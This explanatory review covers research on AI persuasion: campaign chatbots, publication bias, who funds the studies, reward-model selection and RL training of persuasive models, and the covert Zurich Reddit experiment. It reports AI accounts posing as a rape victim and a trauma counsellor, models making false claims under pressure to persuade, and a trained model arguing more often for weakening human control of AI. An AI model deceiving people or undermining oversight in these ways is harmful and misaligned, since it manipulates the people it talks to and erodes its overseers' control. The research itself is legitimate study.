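American campaigns have begun inviting voters to talk with chatbots. In October 2026 CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described a growing number of campaigns whose chatbots text voters, answer their questions from approved material and in some cases try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that an outside group set up a similar assistant for a state Supreme Court race after finding that most residents had not decided how to vote. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the texting business expect AI to transform campaigning, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't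 improve.

Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long exchanges. Suppose, generously, that the chatbot had the same effect on everyone who replied as in the open conversation about basic income, where it raised support for the side it argued by 21 percentage points. The campaign would gain about 360 supporters, or less than 0.4 per cent of the voters it targeted. The gain would probably be smaller for a choice between two candidates. One campaign is limited evidence, and others may get more replies, but the reply rate would have to be many times higher for the overall effect to come close to the one in the experiments.

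Such a gain could still be worth paying for. Simon quotes an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but not revolutionary, and it would shrink or disappear if fewer people replied than the estimate assumes.

A telephone call might hold people's attention better than a text. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, Ethan Busby and colleagues had AI agents call about 4,300 Americans and try to change their views on government spending on either defence or aid to the poor. The agents used the same instructions but had randomly assigned male or female voices. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that the voice made no meaningful difference to how persuasive the calls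 were, and that people changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor.

The experiment shows that researchers can now study AI persuasion in live speech. But the team had recruited the participants through a survey company and questioned them online before the calls, so the experiment doesn't show how many strangers would stay on the line. It also had no human callers to compare with the AI. That comparison would be an interesting test of the AI's lead over the debaters and canvassers, because an AI on the telephone can't deliver 300 words in a second.

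### Looking for AI persuasion in the world

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, its effects should be visible by now. He first cites the 2026 midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. The Republicans lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, the opposite of what he would expect if AI had won over voters late in the campaign.

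This part of Tadepalli's case is weak. Advertisements made with AI lack the replies that seem to make AI conversations effective. There is also no comparison group. The Republicans might have done slightly worse without the advertisements, and an effect of half a point would be undetectable in an election that depended on many other things. George Creel made the same mistake as Tadepalli when he credited his committee with America's popularity after a victory.

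Tadepalli also points to covert foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign had spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is better evidence that reaching an audience is hard, though it covers only campaigns that OpenAI caught, and those used models that are now old.

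Simon argues more carefully that getting people's attention comes before persuading them and is harder. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, similarly told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots." The low reply rate to campaign texts and the rare openings on the chatbot platform support this view. The donation result is evidence against any claim that AI's effects appear only in survey answers, but it is consistent with Simon's argument because the researchers already had the participants' attention.

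Linch goes further and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader, giving more weight to how little visible effect it has had in the world than to its success in experiments. Part of this disagreement is about what persuasive ability includes. A canvasser has to keep a stranger at the door, but in the experiments neither the AI nor the human persuaders had to win people's attention. Estimates of AI's influence on an election should count that ability, while the experiments are a reliable guide to what happens once a person has started talking to a chatbot.

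Linch also describes AI persuading people who had not been recruited for a study. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had used for its tests. The replies changed people's minds often enough to rank around the 98th percentile of the forum's users, whereas human evaluators in OpenAI's test had placed GPT-4o near the 78th. The AI had invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and the researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry. Experiments that forbid such lies may therefore understate what an unscrupulous user could achieve. But the forum's members had asked strangers to argue with them, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

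People who ask a chatbot about politics are in a similar position. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterms. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. At that rate, 100 million conversations would contain about 10,000 such requests, each from someone who wanted an answer and might be about to vote. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be the hardest to persuade, because they tend to be the most politically engaged, but that may be less true of people who ask a chatbot whom to vote for.

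## Who pays for AI persuasion tests and who can use the results

Published estimates of persuasion can be too high even if every researcher is honest. Small studies often overestimate or underestimate the true effect by several percentage points, and the overestimates are more likely to be published. This publication bias is hard to measure because outsiders rarely see unpublished results.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) uses data from two American "nudge units", teams that help government agencies test small changes to their letters and emails, such as a postcard encouraging people to repair their homes. The units shared the results of every trial since 2015, 87 per cent of which had never appeared in a paper. The table compares the trials that suited the analysis with similar ones from academic journals. The effect is the extra share of people who did what the message asked.

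| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Typical number who received each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

If a trial can reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, it needs a measured difference of about 4.4 points to reach statistical significance. If the true effect were 1.4 points, any significant gain in a trial of that size would overstate it at least threefold. The academic papers show signs of selection for significant results. More than four times as many narrowly passed the usual significance test as narrowly failed it, while the nudge units' trials showed no such imbalance. In an earlier working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) estimated that a trial without a significant result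 had about a one-in-ten chance of publication.

DellaVigna and Linos at first concluded that publication bias could explain the whole gap between 8.7 and 1.4 points. In the final version of their paper, they put its share at about 70 per cent and attributed most of the rest to differences between the nudges, such as academics more often approaching people in person. The published record also seems to have misled forecasters. When they asked people to predict the nudge units' average effect, the median answer was 4 points, although nudge practitioners came close with 1.95.

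The 70 per cent figure does not apply to AI persuasion, where the largest recent studies have enough participants to detect effects of a point or less. Researchers can still be selective about which model, topic or outcome they report. They guard against this by preregistering, which means filing their questions and planned analysis before they collect data. But preregistration does not oblige anyone to publish, and a company can still run ten tests in private and announce only the most favourable result.

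### Who ran the main studies

An AI developer could gain from a high persuasion score, which would appeal to advertisers, or from a low one, which would reassure regulators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all tested their own models and reported the results themselves, much as the WebOps contractor assessed its own work for Central Command. This is a reason to want outside checks, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Anthropic released the arguments from its 2024 test for others to use, and Google DeepMind reported the inconvenient finding that Gemini had changed what people did with their bonus money.

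*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) tested a writing tool that Meta offers to its advertisers, so Meta stood to benefit if the model wrote persuasive ads.

The UK AI Security Institute worked with several universities on *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) and on the 2026 comparison of AI with elite debaters. The institute exists to study AI's dangers, so it has some interest in finding them, though the government that funds it also wants AI companies to invest in Britain and might prefer reassurance. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports work on AI risk, paid for the eight-week chatbot experiment.

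| Study | Who ran or funded it | Result that might suit them | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, universities, Leverhulme Trust | AI is persuasive enough to need watching | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, universities | The same | Yes |
| Velez and colleagues, 2026 | Columbia, Yale, Coefficient Giving | For the funder, a large effect; for the academics, a surprising one | Yes |
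| Jiang and colleagues, 2025 | Meta | AI text wins more clicks | None mentioned in the main text |

All four teams disclosed who employed them. The 2025 British team also published its code and replication materials and marked which analyses it had planned in advance. Velez's team disclosed its grant and its use of AI tools in the design, analysis and writing. The Meta paper states that every author was a current or former employee of the company.

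Simpson had no independent studies to compare with the military-funded ones. AI persuasion studies with different sponsors can be roughly compared. The average conversation in the 2025 British study moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. If answers on that scale had a standard deviation (SD) of 25 to 30 points, that is 0.31 to 0.38 SD. In a foundation-funded study of American voters, the open conversation about basic income moved people by 0.36 SD. The similar results make it less likely that either sponsor's interests produced the large immediate effects. However, the teams are not wholly separate, since David Rand was a senior author of the British study and Velez's team thanks him for comments.

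### What makes a model more persuasive

The 2025 study, published in *Science* that December, is the broadest investigation so far of what makes an AI model more persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect.

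| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o in place of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply, for two open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A second model choosing the reply, for commercial models | 0.6 |
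| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | 0.3, possibly chance |

Hackenburg and colleagues asked whether persuasive power would belong to whoever could afford the largest models. Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave every model the same further training, but size had no reliable effect among commercial models, which companies refine in different and undisclosed ways. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.2 points predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed.

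Small models could also catch up with larger ones in persuasiveness. One open model with 8 billion parameters had a persuasive effect of about 6 points. When a second model chose its replies, the effect rose to about 9 points, the same level as the earlier GPT-4o. Many models of that size run on a laptop, so safeguards at the largest companies would not stop a determined propagandist from using one.

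The effects partly lasted. Participants who had talked to GPT-4o and answered again a month later retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original change. In the later experiments with debaters, about 15 per cent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. These figures suggest steady fading, although the two studies used different models.

Greater persuasion also came with some loss of accuracy. The models made 466,769 checkable claims, and another model with access to web search rated 81 per cent of them as more accurate than not. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). When the researchers told the later GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, opinions moved by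 15.9 points and about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones and adds false ones. Models were generally more persuasive in conditions where they made more claims, whether or not the extra claims were true. If this explanation is right, a developer could make a model more accurate without making it much less persuasive. Training on successful conversations did roughly this, raising the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points and leaving persuasion almost unchanged.

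### From a score to a training signal

The researchers trained the second model in the table, the one that chose replies, on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far each person's opinion moved. This model, a version of GPT-4o, read an unfinished conversation and predicted the final change of opinion. Developers call such a predictor a reward model. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect.

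The gain came from selecting the reply with the highest predicted effect, without changing the persuading model itself. If the predicted effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 replies will average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The method therefore works only if the replies differ, and the researchers suspect that commercial models gained less because their replies were too similar.

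Meta's team used a reward model to change the persuader. Facebook advertisers had long tried out several texts with the same picture and the same target audience, which left a record of which text drew more clicks. Jiang's team arranged these texts in pairs and trained a reward model to give each text a score, *r*, so that

probability that text A draws more clicks than text B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A))

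Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one unit gives 73. The team then trained a language model, AdLlama, by having it write advertisements repeatedly and adjusting it towards those that earned the highest

reward = *r* − *β* × drift − *α* × length

Drift measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the starting model, and *α* and *β* set the size of the two penalties. The length penalty was necessary because the model had tended to write overly long texts. The same procedure would work with any score that can be assigned to a text, including a change of opinion in a persuasion test.

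For ten weeks from February 2024, the team randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that imitated sample advertisements. Advertisers could ignore the suggestions. About 3.1 per cent of views led to a click with the older model and 3.3 per cent with AdLlama, a relative increase of 6.7 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 13 per cent. The difference is two extra clicks per thousand views, or about 0.01 SD. A gain this small is still worth having for a company that sells advertising on Facebook's scale.

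The trial is good evidence that training on click data increases clicks in ordinary use. It did not test whether AI writes better advertisements than people do, since both groups had an AI model. Jiang's team calls the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but did not analyse purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Part of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 versions of their texts, compared with 16.8 in the other group, and Facebook's software favours the versions that do best.

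Training a model to persuade may also affect what it does when nobody has asked it to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) took the arguments Anthropic had released from its 2024 test, removed the deliberately deceptive ones, and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rest, all of which were on harmless topics. The researchers then presented the model with 600 claims, each from a simulated user who disagreed with it, and counted how often the model tried to persuade the user that the claim was true.

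| Kind of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

The rise for conspiracy theories is striking because the training material contained none. But the researchers compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so some of the change may come from learning to answer any claim with a one-sided essay, as the training examples did. The test also counted attempts to persuade, not successes, and one small model is weak evidence of how large ones would behave. The study does show how easily material from a persuasion test can be used to train a model to persuade.

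### Should evaluators publish what works?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) call persuasive capacity "fundamentally dual-use", and their experiments illustrate this. Each of 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted the AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. When the researchers told the models to use only accurate information, the arguments for the conspiracy lost most of their effect, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to make them. Later corrections also reversed the increase in belief.

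A propagandist could learn from this study that the method works, and a developer could learn how to limit it. They do not benefit equally, because the accuracy instruction protects people only if whoever runs the model includes it, and someone running a model on their own computer can leave it out.

Critics of such research can argue that an evaluation may produce the data and methods needed to build the persuasive AI it measures. This is a stronger objection than that results might reach the wrong readers. Before the 2025 British study, anyone who wanted to train a model on changes in political opinion would have needed tens of thousands of conversations with people who had rated their views before and after, which are slow and expensive to collect. The study also compared eight styles of argument, reported which worked best, and showed that a cheap model could match an expensive one. Project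 Revere had produced similarly practical advice about leaflets.

The reply is that the capability will develop anyway, and that only its owners will know about it if there is no public research. Meta's trial ended in April 2024, seven months before the British experiments began, and used data the company already held as its training signal. Without public research, regulators might still be concentrating on personal data, which adds less than half a point, and might not know that persuasive models tend to be less accurate. No one outside the companies would know which defences work.

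This reply is more convincing as a case for running the tests than for releasing everything they produce, because some items would help an attacker more than others. The finding that facts and evidence persuade people is hard to keep secret and useful to honest campaigners. But a trained reward model could be used as soon as it was released, and few people need a copy to understand the results. Researchers could publish average effects, accuracy figures and a full description of the method while withholding the reward model and the most persuasive conversations. They could also let approved researchers analyse the withheld material on a secure computer, or tell developers about a weakness some months before telling the public.

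Each of these options makes the work harder to check, which matters more when the evaluator has a stake in the result. A company could cite safety as a reason to withhold data that would embarrass it. The nudge units' approach offers a partial solution. They gave their complete records to two outside researchers, who published the unflattering average result without publishing every trial. Even so, at least one of the researchers disclosed a possibly relevant financial relationship. An AI developer could similarly share all its internal persuasion tests, including those it never announced, while keeping its reward models private.

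### Persuading strangers without asking

The covert experiment on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView raised the separate question of whether researchers may try to persuade people who have not agreed to take part. According to The Decoder, the University of Zurich team's AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Forum members award a delta to someone who has changed their view. A second model read each target's posting history and guessed their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions to that model, in which the researchers falsely told it that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

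The researchers argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unworkable. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal.

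The need for secrecy might excuse hiding which comments came from a machine, but it does not explain the invented identities, one of which was a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These identities also damaged the measurement, because readers may have been persuaded by the claimed experience rather than the argument. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but nobody from Zurich had done so. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell laboratory that studies online communities, said that members of a forum for honest disagreement now had reason to wonder whether they were arguing with a bot, a harm that checking each comment could not prevent.

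The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the team switched to arguments based on personal profiles without seeking new approval. The university has since promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities beforehand.

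After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data. This protects the forum's members from further use of their conversations, but the results were already public. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the draft estimated the AI comments to be three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Pursuit criticises the study for not accounting for trolls, deleted posts or other bots on the forum, any of which could have distorted that figure. Other researchers cannot measure any distortion because the data is no longer in use.

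Other designs avoid some of these problems but create others. OpenAI used old posts from the same forum, so it deceived no members, but it could not observe whether anyone changed their mind. The British participants in 2025 knew from the consent form that they might talk to an AI model, and the researchers explained the study to them afterwards. Meta tested its advertisements on people who had not signed up for an experiment, though they knew they were looking at advertising. Velez's team came closest to studying the Zurich question with participants' permission, but it had to rely on the few voters who accepted, and asking in advance may have made some of them wary.
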